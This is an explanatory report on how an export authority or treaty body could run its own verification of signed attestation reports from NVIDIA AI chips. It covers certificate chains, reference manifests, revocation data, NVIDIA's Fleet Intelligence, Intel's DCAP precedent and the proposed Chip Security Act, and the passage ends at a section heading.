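# Regulator-run verification of AI chips using the chipmaker's published certificates and reference values

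## How a chip's signed report is checked, and who takes part

AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by NVIDIA. Recent ones can produce a signed report of their identity and firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Attestation means producing such a report in a form that a remote party can check. The verifier is the software that checks the report, together with the body that runs that software. NVIDIA offers its own online checking service. In a regulator-run design, an export authority or treaty body ("the authority") checks the reports instead, using its own software and rules, and the chipmaker only publishes the material needed for the check.

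The most immediate use is export control. Inspectors who visit data centers read serial numbers off labels, which smugglers can copy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly schemed to ship servers illegally to China and set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. The paper suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and then confirming with attestation by a powered-on chip, which takes more time and money. A replica would fail the second check because it has no key to sign with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for verification that would also apply to a treaty. Parties who suspect their rivals of breaking the rules have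 a motive to race ahead themselves, and reports that outsiders can verify would weaken that motive.

### Signatures, hashes and certificate chains

A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The holder signs files with the private key and keeps that key secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key signed a given file and that the file has not changed since. The public key is of no practical help in forging a signature, so a regulator can check a chip's signature without holding any of the chip's or chipmaker's secrets.

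A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of firmware or configuration that the chip has recorded. To check whether a chip runs a particular firmware version, a verifier needs only the hash that version should produce, called the reference value.

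A signature is of little use unless the checker knows who holds the public key that verifies it. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given holder. The certificate's signer may need a certificate too, and so on up a chain to a root certificate, which its owner signs with its own key. Because no one else signs the root certificate, the checker has to get a copy from a source it trusts and store it in advance.

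AI systems have recently weakened some signature schemes. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports a lower cost of forging signatures made with old, short RSA keys, while keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a newer scheme, that affects no system in production. NVIDIA's H100 uses elliptic-curve keys, which belong to a different family. In October 2026 the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake warned that a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme might fail within months. Yehuda Lindell, who heads the cryptography team at the exchange Coinbase, replied that he knew of no evidence of a break, according to 胡 (2026), in *擅长数学的AI，能否成为“解密高手”*. The warning is relevant here because the factory fixes a chip's identity key permanently, so if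 the scheme failed, no software update could give chips already sold a new fused key.

### What the chip does at start-up

A GPU starts in stages, and each stage checks the next before letting it run. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the sequence for the H100 from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, because NVIDIA publishes little of it. A small security processor on the chip starts first, from code fixed in the silicon. It launches a second processor, which manages the rest of the GPU, only after checking NVIDIA's signature on that processor's firmware.

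Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe secure boot, which lets the chip run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. This protects the chip but gives a remote party no evidence about it, and signed firmware can still be out of date. They therefore treat attestation as an extra step, in which the hardware supplies evidence of its identity, its firmware level and its owner's configuration.

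The evidence depends on measurements that later software cannot quietly replace. Security hardware achieves this by folding each new measurement into the old value instead of writing over it. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) gives the steps for the Trusted Platform Module, a security component in many computers. The module reads the stored value, hashes the new data, joins the two end to end, hashes the result and stores that:

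new value = H(old value ∥ H(new data))

Here H is the hash function and ∥ means concatenation. A malicious program that starts late can add to the record, but it cannot restore the value the record would have had without it. NVIDIA's GPUs can store up to 64 measurements in hardware and support this kind of extension.

The chip then has to sign the record with a key unique to it. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on each H100 and issues an identity certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The H100 signs reports with a separate attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives this key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware, so different firmware leads to a different key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. From the bottom up, the chain has five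 certificates: the attestation certificate, the identity certificate, one for the NVIDIA office that provisions chips, one for the chip model, and NVIDIA's root.

Like GPUs, the BlueField-3 network processor combines a certificate installed during production with others that it generates each time it starts, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

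### The roles in the IETF architecture

Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, January 2023), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the parties to an attestation and what each supplies. The document is informational, not a standard, and prescribes no message format. NVIDIA uses the RFC's terms in its guide to network devices.

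The attester is the device that produces evidence, in this case the AI chip. An endorser vouches for the device, for instance by certifying that the private half of a signing key exists only inside its hardware. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved firmware should produce. The manufacturer typically acts as both endorser and reference value provider, as NVIDIA already does through a public service documented on the IETF wiki. The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values, then issues a signed conclusion called the attestation result. The relying party, such as a licensing officer or a treaty state, acts on that result.

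The verifier owner writes the appraisal policy, which determines what evidence passes. The relying party's owner writes a separate policy on what to do with the results. Having separate policies allows different responses to the same result. For example, if a verifier finds that a chip is genuine but runs firmware two versions old, a licensing office could accept this from one operator and open an inquiry into another.

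One organization may hold several of these roles. Birkholz and colleagues describe a verifier that stores the endorser's public key, or a certificate for it, as its starting point for trust. A relying party needs only the verifier's key, because the verifier signs the results. A treaty state could therefore rely on results about chips from several manufacturers without learning to read any manufacturer's evidence. Every device has some component that nothing else measures, such as start-up code in read-only memory. Birkholz and colleagues call this component a root of trust, and the verifier has only an endorsement as a basis for trusting it.

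### Two routes for the evidence

In RFC 9334's passport model, the attester sends evidence to a verifier, receives an attestation result and shows it to any relying party that asks. With AI chips, the data center operator would fetch and present the result. In the background-check model, the operator gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier without trying to read it.

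The passport route suits a treaty with many members, since one result can serve them all. However, the operator chooses when to fetch a result and may go on showing it after the chip's state has changed, so each relying party needs a rule on how old a result may be. The background-check route lets the relying party choose when the chip is checked, but more parties see the evidence, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows which devices run weak firmware can choose targets more effectively. For export control, the difference may not matter much, because if the licensing office and the verifier are part of the same authority, the background check becomes a single exchange between the operator and that authority.

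### One report, from chip to decision

Suppose an authority wants to check one H100 in a licensed data center abroad. The authority's verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the operator.

Intel (2026), which runs its own attestation service, explains that GPU evidence comes from the NVIDIA driver on the server where the GPU sits. Every request and reply therefore passes through a machine the operator controls. The operator can refuse the request, delay it or pass it to a different genuine chip. It can also leave the chip switched off or in its shipping crate, where it cannot reply. The operator cannot edit the report, because the signature would no longer match, or send an old report, which would contain the wrong nonce.

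The chipmaker's design determines what the report contains. The chip signs the verifier's nonce together with its measurements. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier requested it, but not when the chip took the measurements, some of which may date from its last start-up.

Once the evidence arrives, the verifier follows the certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also checks the chipmaker's revocation data, which lists certificates that should no longer be trusted. After checking the signature and the nonce, it compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference manifests, signed files that each contain the reference values for one driver or firmware version. Then it applies the appraisal policy and signs an attestation result.

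The licensing officer takes the last step. Under RFC 9334, a relying party does not believe a device is compliant until it has an authentic result that satisfies its policy, so if an operator sends no report, the case stays open. A pass is not enough on its own, because a smuggled H100 is still a genuine H100 and can run approved firmware. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example about office laptops, where a company may want only the machines it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The officer therefore also has to compare the chip's identity with a chip registry, the authority's record of which chips exist, who holds them and where they should be.

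### Moving the verifier to the authority

The regulator-run design changes who holds two of these roles and leaves the rest alone.

| Role | Check hosted by the chipmaker | Check run by the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Chip at the operator's site | Chip at the operator's site |
| Endorser | Chipmaker | Chipmaker |
| Reference value provider | Chipmaker | Chipmaker |
| Verifier | Chipmaker | Authority |
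| Verifier owner (writes the appraisal policy) | Chipmaker | Authority |
| Relying party | Licensing officer or treaty state | Licensing officer or treaty state |
| Relying party owner (sets rules for using results) | Authority or treaty state | Authority or treaty state |

Intel provides a commercial precedent. It ordinarily forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA and passes on the verdict, and it issues no result when NVIDIA's service is unavailable. It can also use a local verifier to compare the evidence with reference values without NVIDIA's verdict, but it still depends on NVIDIA for the reference manifests and certificate status.

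Some proposals for export enforcement give the regulator a smaller role. In the location checks that Avellar and Grunewald outline, chipmakers would run the landmark servers, which sit at known locations and time a chip's signed reply to limit how far away it could be. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, would only ask exporters or users to start the test, so it would be acting on the chipmaker's measurements.

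An authority might want to run its own verifier so that it does not have to accept a verdict it cannot inspect. The chipmaker's service can tell a treaty state that a chip passed without showing how it reached that result, and the chipmaker also sells the chips. With its own verifier, the authority can read the code, set stricter rules than the chipmaker would, and show a doubtful state how it reached a conclusion. The main limitation is that the verdict still depends on the chipmaker's certificates and reference values. If NVIDIA, or an intruder in its factory systems, signed an identity certificate for a key held outside any chip, even carefully written verifier software would accept forged reports made with that key. If NVIDIA published reference values for firmware with a hidden flaw, chips running that firmware would pass.

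## Choosing which parts of the check the authority runs

An authority can take over all, some or none of three parts of the check: the checking software, the appraisal policy, and the computer on which they run. The table compares four designs, with the authority's share growing from top to bottom. "Published endorsements" means the chipmaker's identity certificates, reference manifests and revocation data.

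| Design | Who sees the evidence | Who can alter the policy | Who can suppress a failure | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker appraises and reports a verdict | Operator, chipmaker | Chipmaker | Chipmaker; also the operator, if it delivers the verdicts | Chipmaker |
| Operator runs the chipmaker's software | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator; chipmaker, by withholding endorsements |
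| Authority runs the chipmaker's software | Operator, authority | Authority; chipmaker, through software updates | Authority; chipmaker, through its code | Authority; chipmaker, by withholding endorsements |
| Authority runs its own software on published endorsements | Operator, authority | Authority | Authority | Authority; chipmaker, by withholding new endorsements |

The designs differ in who controls a report after the chip signs it, but in all of them the operator sees the evidence and can refuse to send it, which leaves the check unresolved. An authority that runs its own verifier could also suppress failures, perhaps to spare a favored exporter, so other parties need a way to audit its results.

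### A verdict from the chipmaker

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is a working example of a check run by the chipmaker. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, a program on the server sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS, which fetches the matching reference manifest from another NVIDIA service and returns a signed attestation result. NVIDIA also runs the service that reports whether the certificate used to sign a manifest is still valid.

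NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS promotes it as a way for organizations to avoid building their own attestation infrastructure. This is an advantage for a licensing office without engineers, which only has to check NVIDIA's signature on the result. NVIDIA also knows its own hardware best and can tighten the rules for everyone as soon as it learns of a flaw. But if NVIDIA relaxed a rule or introduced a bug, the office would keep receiving validly signed passes.

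### What Fleet Intelligence gives BIS

NVIDIA has built a monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence, on top of NRAS. In December 2025 NVIDIA presented it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves, mainly to track power use, errors and configuration. It has since become a compliance tool. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers reportedly had to join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. NVIDIA said the tool covers over 100,000 data center GPUs and is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits".

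NVIDIA appraises the evidence. NVIDIA explains that a small program called an agent runs on each GPU server and collects signed measurements from the GPU. The agent sends them to NRAS, which compares them with the reference manifests and returns a pass or fail to the Fleet Intelligence service. The operator sees the outcome on a dashboard. The checks run daily or on the operator's request. NVIDIA has released the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but the comparison happens on NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA appears to make the location estimate as well, because Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, describes an estimate based on how long messages take to travel between customers' systems and NVIDIA's servers.

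The figure of 100,000 GPUs overstates how many NVIDIA can attest this way. Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of GPU but offers attestation only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for Hopper, which includes the H100. NVIDIA has not broken the total down by model. Hopper chips can also sign reports, so an authority running its own verifier could cover at least some chips that Fleet Intelligence does not attest.

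NVIDIA has not explained what BIS receives. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes customers doing the verifying, and in its product description it mentions reports they can download, which show each GPU's current integrity status. NVIDIA most likely means that an operator would show such a report to a BIS auditor. BIS would then get a summary of NVIDIA's verdict from the company under audit, without the chip's signed evidence. NVIDIA does not mention a signature on the downloaded report. An auditor could reduce the risk of an edited file by watching the operator run a new check on the dashboard, but the verdict would still be NVIDIA's.

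Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists other gaps in the announcement. NVIDIA did not say when the requirement starts, which GPU generations it covers, what happens to operators that decline, or whether BIS will receive any data outside audits. The last gap matters most for enforcement because, if BIS sees results only during an audit, it may not learn that a chip stopped reporting in March until an auditor visits in October.

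### Running NVIDIA's software

NVIDIA also distributes checking software that others can run. The *Introduction* to its command-line attestation tool lists two modes. In remote mode, the tool gets a verdict from NRAS. In local mode, the default, it does the comparison on the user's own computer. The user can supply a nonce and a policy file written in Rego, a language for rules that software can apply automatically. The tool prints its results as structured text.

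An operator can use this tool to check its own chips. A cloud company that suspects a supplier of selling it tampered GPUs has good reason to run the tool honestly. An export authority can't rely on that honesty, because the operator may be the party it suspects. The operator could substitute a more lenient policy file, run the tool only on chips that will pass, or edit its text output. One remedy is to run the checking software inside a protected environment that signs evidence about itself. The authority would then have to verify that evidence, so it would still need a verifier.

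The authority can avoid most of these problems by running the tool on its own computer. The tool can read evidence from a file instead of from a GPU in the same machine, so an inspector in Washington could send a nonce to a data center in Malaysia, receive a file of evidence, and appraise it against BIS's policy on a BIS computer. NVIDIA would not see the verdict, but it might still see requests for manifests and certificate status unless the authority worked from stored copies. The tool accepts a different address for the manifest service, so the authority could direct the tool to a copy.

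NVIDIA would still control how the tool interprets the evidence. The authority can write rules only about the facts that NVIDIA's code extracts, such as a driver version or whether a measurement matched. If the code mishandled one kind of measurement, a bad chip could pass even a strict policy. NVIDIA publishes its attestation development kit as open source, which reduces this risk. The authority's engineers can review one version of the code and keep using it, refusing updates until they have examined the changes. They will eventually have to accept updates to support new chip generations.

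### Writing separate software

An authority that writes its own verifier no longer depends on NVIDIA's code, but it may make mistakes of its own. Checking a certificate chain involves many small steps, and a program that skips one may accept forgeries while still handling every genuine chip correctly, so routine use would not reveal the error. More people use NVIDIA's tool, so someone is more likely to notice a fault in it.

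An authority could begin with NVIDIA's software while writing its own, then run both programs on the same evidence files. If the results differ, either one program has a bug or the evidence is unusual, so an engineer should investigate. Under a treaty, two rival states could each write a verifier and compare results, so neither would have to trust the other's programmers. Both programs would still rely on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, so a false reference value would cause the same error in both.

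Intel's local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs is the closest existing example, and evidently a company outside NVIDIA can do this work. But Intel sells its results to customers who want their chips to pass, while an export authority has to expect operators who try to deceive it.

### Intel's move from a mandatory service to published data

Intel has moved its processors from a check that only Intel could run to one that others can run. According to an article by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues from Intel and NVIDIA, a cloud provider, a software vendor or the customer can operate the attestation service for protected workloads on Intel processors. The only service they name for protected workloads on NVIDIA GPUs is NRAS.

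The Intel change concerned Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature launched in 2015. SGX runs a program inside an enclave, a region of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor can sign evidence of which program the enclave contains. At first Intel used a group signature scheme called EPID, which shows that a genuine Intel processor produced the evidence but hides which one. Intel's software also encrypted the signature so that only Intel's servers could read it. Anyone who wanted to rely on an enclave had to register with Intel, send the evidence to the Intel Attestation Service and accept the signed verdict it returned.

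In 2018 Intel introduced an alternative, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Intel's engineers explained that some data centers could not reach an internet service while running, and that some organizations did not want an outside company making trust decisions for them. They added that peer-to-peer systems would do better without a single point of verification, and that some customers had requirements that conflicted with EPID's anonymity. An export authority would also be reluctant to outsource the decision, and it would have no use for anonymity because its chip registry depends on telling chips apart.

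DCAP replaced the group signature with an ordinary elliptic-curve signature and gave each platform its own Intel certificate. A data center can download the certificates and related data in advance, then verify evidence without contacting Intel. Intel released a verification library that others can use as is, modify or replace.

The transition to DCAP took about seven years. DCAP depended on a hardware feature that older processors lacked, so Intel kept the old EPID-based service running alongside it. Intel's mainstream server processors launched in 2021 supported only DCAP. Intel closed the old service in April 2025.

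Intel kept the functions that require its keys or knowledge of its hardware. It still issues the platform certificates, publishes revocation lists, and signs the data that show which firmware versions are up to date. It also supplies the small enclave that certifies the signing key on each machine. If Intel declares a firmware version out of date after someone discovers a flaw, an outside verifier receives that status in Intel's data. The verifier's owner then decides whether to reject affected machines at once or allow a month for repairs.

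NVIDIA could make a move similar to Intel's with less disruption. Its data center GPUs already carry individual certificates, and it already publishes reference manifests, so it would not have to wait for a new generation of hardware. The Intel case is weaker evidence about whether NVIDIA would want to make the change. Intel changed course because paying customers wanted to run their own checks, whereas NVIDIA's customers have less to gain from a verifier run by their regulator.

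### The two routes on Android phones

Android app developers can get a verdict on a phone from Google, much as a regulator might get one from a chipmaker, or they can check the phone themselves. Google's Play Integrity service reports whether a phone is genuine and runs Google-certified software, using criteria that Google sets. With hardware key attestation, the phone's security hardware produces a certificate chain that records facts about the phone, such as whether it is locked against unofficial operating systems. The developer checks the chain on its own server, using root certificates and a revocation list that Google publishes, and decides what to accept.

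The choice affects users of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that Google has not certified. Their phones fail the stricter levels of Google's Play Integrity check, but a bank that checks key attestation itself can still accept them by adding GrapheneOS's keys to its approved list. An export authority with its own verifier could likewise decide which firmware versions to accept.

### Powers in the Chip Security Act

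The main US proposal for a legal basis is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) offered a version as an addition to the annual defense bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within 210 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would report to Congress on possible mechanisms. Draft regulations would follow within 270 days, and a final rule within a year.

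The amendment would give the Secretary three powers that bear on a government-run check:

- to verify the ownership and location of an exported chip "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate"
- to keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each
- to require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips to supply the information needed for that record, such as essential information about the security mechanisms

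The power to verify seems broad enough for Commerce, through BIS, to run its own verifier, but the power to demand information is narrower. Commerce could argue that it cannot keep an accurate record without the certificates and reference values that identify a chip. NVIDIA could reply that recording locations and users does not require firmware measurements. The amendment would not expressly require a chipmaker to publish endorsements or to keep publishing them for older chips. A final rule could settle this by defining endorsements as essential information.

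The amendment accepts several kinds of mechanism, including periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic statements by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, and location checks through a "trusted landmark server". The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but a person signs them, not a chip. Commerce could also approve other mechanisms that demonstrate "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip to a prohibited destination, and signed reports from chips could qualify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that on-site inspections are optional because Commerce chooses the mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, read the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman's main objection is that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an operator could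 move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. A remote check with a fresh nonce needs no travel, so BIS could run one without warning.

The amendment does not specify who would run the verifier or the landmark server, but one provision suggests that companies would. The final rule may require companies to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This requirement makes sense only if someone other than BIS learns of the failure first. If BIS ran the verifier, it would learn of the failure directly, and the chip's operator could use the same period to explain it.

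The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, or features that would hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. It does not clearly ban such requirements either, so lawyers could disagree about whether Commerce might impose them under other powers. The hardware limit should not obstruct a government-run verifier, which would use the signing keys and driver interfaces that NVIDIA's chips already have. The amendment's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, and the Secretary could waive them if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. A treaty body would gain nothing from the Act and would need member states to grant it comparable access.

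Export licenses may offer a quicker route. In November 2026, BIS issued rules that require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). BIS could make each license conditional on the operator answering its requests for evidence. Operators might agree readily. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

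The Act's prospects depend on the defense bill for fiscal 2027, the National Defense Authorization Act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) listed the Chip Security Act among three chip-security bills that lawmakers might attach to the defense bill.

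On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the defense bill, according to a Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval that leaders needed to attach three export-control bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The most prominent is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another of the three. As of December 4 Congress had not released the final text, and its wording may differ from Huizenga's version.

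### Company control or a government check

Some supporters of chip tracking treat company control as a safeguard. Huizenga's amendment would accept a company's statement about its chips only if Commerce determined that the company certifies continuous, secure control over their operation, repair and disposal. A large American cloud company with staff in the building may notice a missing rack sooner than any remote test would. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, in which chipmakers run the landmark servers, also keeps routine data out of government hands, which may make the system more acceptable abroad. The operator of a data center in Jakarta already deals with NVIDIA as a supplier, and may be warier of direct requests from a US enforcement agency. The amendment directs Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, which are part of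 this difficulty.

The industry has publicly questioned whether the bill's tracking mandates are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could implement the safeguards, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim of infeasibility, at least for attestation on recent chips. The association still has a point about accuracy, since nobody has shown that location estimates remain accurate when an operator tries to defeat them.

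Companies in the supply chain also worry about delay. Rudometkin told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. Moving the verifier to BIS need not add delay, because the chip and the server would do the same work whoever receives the evidence. BIS could still cause delays if it had too few staff to resolve failures quickly.

Congress has recently been more concerned with whether it can rely on NVIDIA. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Scott asked whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the committee that smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips, but maintained that the company had complied with export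 controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Two days earlier, after a long closed-door session in the House, a Republican chair had accused Huang of "willful blindness" (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*).

These accusations concern sales and oversight, and nothing in them suggests that NVIDIA has falsified an attestation result. The case for a government-run check does not depend on whether they are true. NVIDIA earns money from the operators whose chips it would be checking, and a failed check could embarrass both the customer and NVIDIA's sales staff. Even an honest company in that position has a reason to treat an ambiguous result as a technical fault. A foreign government that suspects Washington of favoring American firms would also have little reason to accept an American chipmaker's word.

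A government check would reveal some sensitive information about an operator but not its customers' data or models, so confidentiality is a weaker objection than it may seem. Going by the sample output from NVIDIA's command-line tool, the authority would receive each GPU's architecture, firmware and driver versions, along with the nonce, the signed evidence and a certificate. These show which chips an operator has and how well it maintains them. Because they don't show what customers are doing, a government verifier would not detect a Chinese developer renting time on a properly licensed chip in Singapore. Scott raised that kind of remote access at the hearing, and preventing it requires checks on customers, whichever body verifies the hardware.

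BIS could test the value of its own verifier without replacing Fleet Intelligence. It could pick a random sample of the GPUs in the program, send each operator a nonce, and appraise the signed evidence itself. It would then compare its verdicts with NVIDIA's for the same chips that day. If the verdicts agreed over several months, BIS would have grounds to rely on NVIDIA's routine checks and use its own verifier only for spot tests. If chips repeatedly passed NVIDIA's check but failed BIS's, that would justify BIS taking over all the checks.

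## Obtaining the chipmaker's certificates, reference values and revocation data

To check an NVIDIA GPU, an authority's verifier needs a root certificate, the chain of certificates from the root to the chip, reference manifests for the chip's firmware and driver, and revocation data. The chip sends the certificate chain, and NVIDIA provides everything else through downloads and two online services. If the authority queries those services during each check, NVIDIA can see which chips the authority is examining and can halt the checks by closing the services. The authority can largely avoid both problems by keeping its own copies.

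### Root certificates and device chains

NVIDIA ships the root certificate for its GPUs inside its attestation software. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* names the file as `verifier_device_root.pem` and suggests reinstalling the software if the file is missing. An authority that writes its own verifier can take the file from that package, but should check that its hash matches that of a copy obtained by another route, such as one that NVIDIA staff delivered in person. This download needs more care than any later one because an intruder who swapped the root in transit could make the verifier accept forged chips.

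The network devices and switches in a data center also have their own root certificates. NVIDIA's certificate website offers root certificates for two of its network products, along with the certificate chain used to sign their manifests. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* covers switch trays and gives a hash, or fingerprint, for each certificate. The authority should get the fingerprints separately from the certificate files, because someone who controlled the website could change both.

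The rest of the certificate chain comes with the evidence. In the files that Intel describes, each GPU's entry contains the signed report and the certificate chain. NVIDIA says the ConnectX-9 network card's firmware image includes the top three certificates, and the factory adds a fourth in write-protected memory. For switch trays, NVIDIA gives each manufacturing facility its own issuing certificates. If someone stole one facility's signing key, NVIDIA could revoke the matching certificate without affecting other facilities, but genuine devices under that certificate would also fail verification.

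### Reference manifests

NVIDIA calls a reference manifest a RIM, for reference integrity manifest, and distributes these files through its RIM Service. The IETF wiki documents the service's two endpoints, the web addresses that software queries. One returns a list of every manifest's name. The other returns the manifest for a given name. The wiki's sample list, from April 2025, includes these entries:

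| Component | Example name | Apparent contents of the name |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` | Chip model, driver version |
| GPU firmware (VBIOS) | `NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001` | Board and chip numbers, firmware version |
| Network card firmware | `NV_NIC_FIRMWARE_CX7_28.39.4082-LTS_MCX713104AC-ADA` | Product, firmware version, part number |
| Switch firmware | `NV_SWITCH_BIOS_5612_0002_890_96105E0001` | Board and chip numbers, firmware version |

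The naming templates in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the RIM Service have a different number of parts from the sample entries for GPU and switch firmware, so an authority should copy names from the list rather than construct them.

Checking a GPU requires two manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. NVIDIA produces a manifest when it builds each driver or VBIOS version. Together, the two manifests cover the fixed hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware after start-up, settings that change during operation, and the small programs the driver loads onto the GPU.

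The service's reply gives the date NVIDIA last changed the manifest but not how long to keep a copy, so each user has to choose how often to refresh it. Manifests for ConnectX network cards also come with the official firmware releases, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. An authority could get them from any operator that had downloaded the firmware, and check NVIDIA's signature to see whether the operator had altered them.

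### Revocation data

NVIDIA reports revocations through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends a certificate's serial number and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for this service includes a sample answer that NVIDIA produced on September 11, 2024, with the next update due 24 hours later. The sample is for a certificate from the branch that signs H100 reference values, so NVIDIA may use a different interval for the chips' own certificates.

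Revocation is important for AI chips because their certificates may never expire. In a sample result that Intel published for a Blackwell GPU, the chip's certificate chain expires at the end of the year 9999, the conventional way to write "no expiry". If someone extracted the private key from such a chip, NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificate, and every verifier would have to learn of the revocation.

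Chipmakers can also publish a certificate revocation list, a signed file that names every revoked certificate from one issuer. A verifier downloads the list and looks up certificates privately. The certificate that signs manifests for the ConnectX-7 network card includes addresses for both OCSP and a revocation list. For GPU identity certificates, NVIDIA's revocation page describes only OCSP queries. A complete list for GPUs would be the most useful addition to what NVIDIA publishes, because the authority could then check any chip's status without telling NVIDIA which chip it was checking.

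### Keys, licenses and rate limits

NVIDIA has been moving toward requiring customer accounts for its attestation services. It announced in an advisory that the services would require an API key, a secret code that identifies the caller, from August 15, 2025. Requests without a key would then face limits that significantly reduced performance. NVIDIA seems to have delayed the full requirement, because its later *Deployment Guide* calls keys "currently an optional step" that production users will need in the future. NVIDIA says the list of manifest names is available without a key.

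A user creates the key through an NVIDIA account, and NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation* explains that one key works for manifests, revocation queries and the remote verifier. If an authority used a single key, NVIDIA could link all the authority's requests, even those sent from different network addresses.

The advisory gives no figure for the rate limit. Intel allows 1,000 requests per five minutes on its attestation service, or 288,000 a day. An authority that checked the revocation status of 100,000 chips daily, about the number in Fleet Intelligence, would stay within a limit of that size but might exceed NVIDIA's limit for callers without a key.

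The license could be a larger obstacle. NVIDIA's (2026) terms, last modified in September, require a paid license for commercial use of its attestation software and services, while development use is free. An export authority's daily chip checks are not product development, and it is unclear whether they count as commercial use. The authority would need a separate agreement, because the standard commercial terms suit a regulator badly. They let NVIDIA or an independent auditor inspect the customer's usage records, normally no more than once a year, so NVIDIA could gain a right to examine the records of an authority that was investigating it. They also grant rights only for the length of the subscription, so it is unclear whether an authority could keep using stored manifests after its subscription lapsed.

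The free tier would not solve this. NVIDIA's (2025) terms for research users exclude production use and offer no service guarantee. They also forbid using the services' output to develop competing products without NVIDIA's written approval, and NVIDIA could argue that a government verifier competes with NVIDIA's own verifier.

### What NVIDIA learns from live queries

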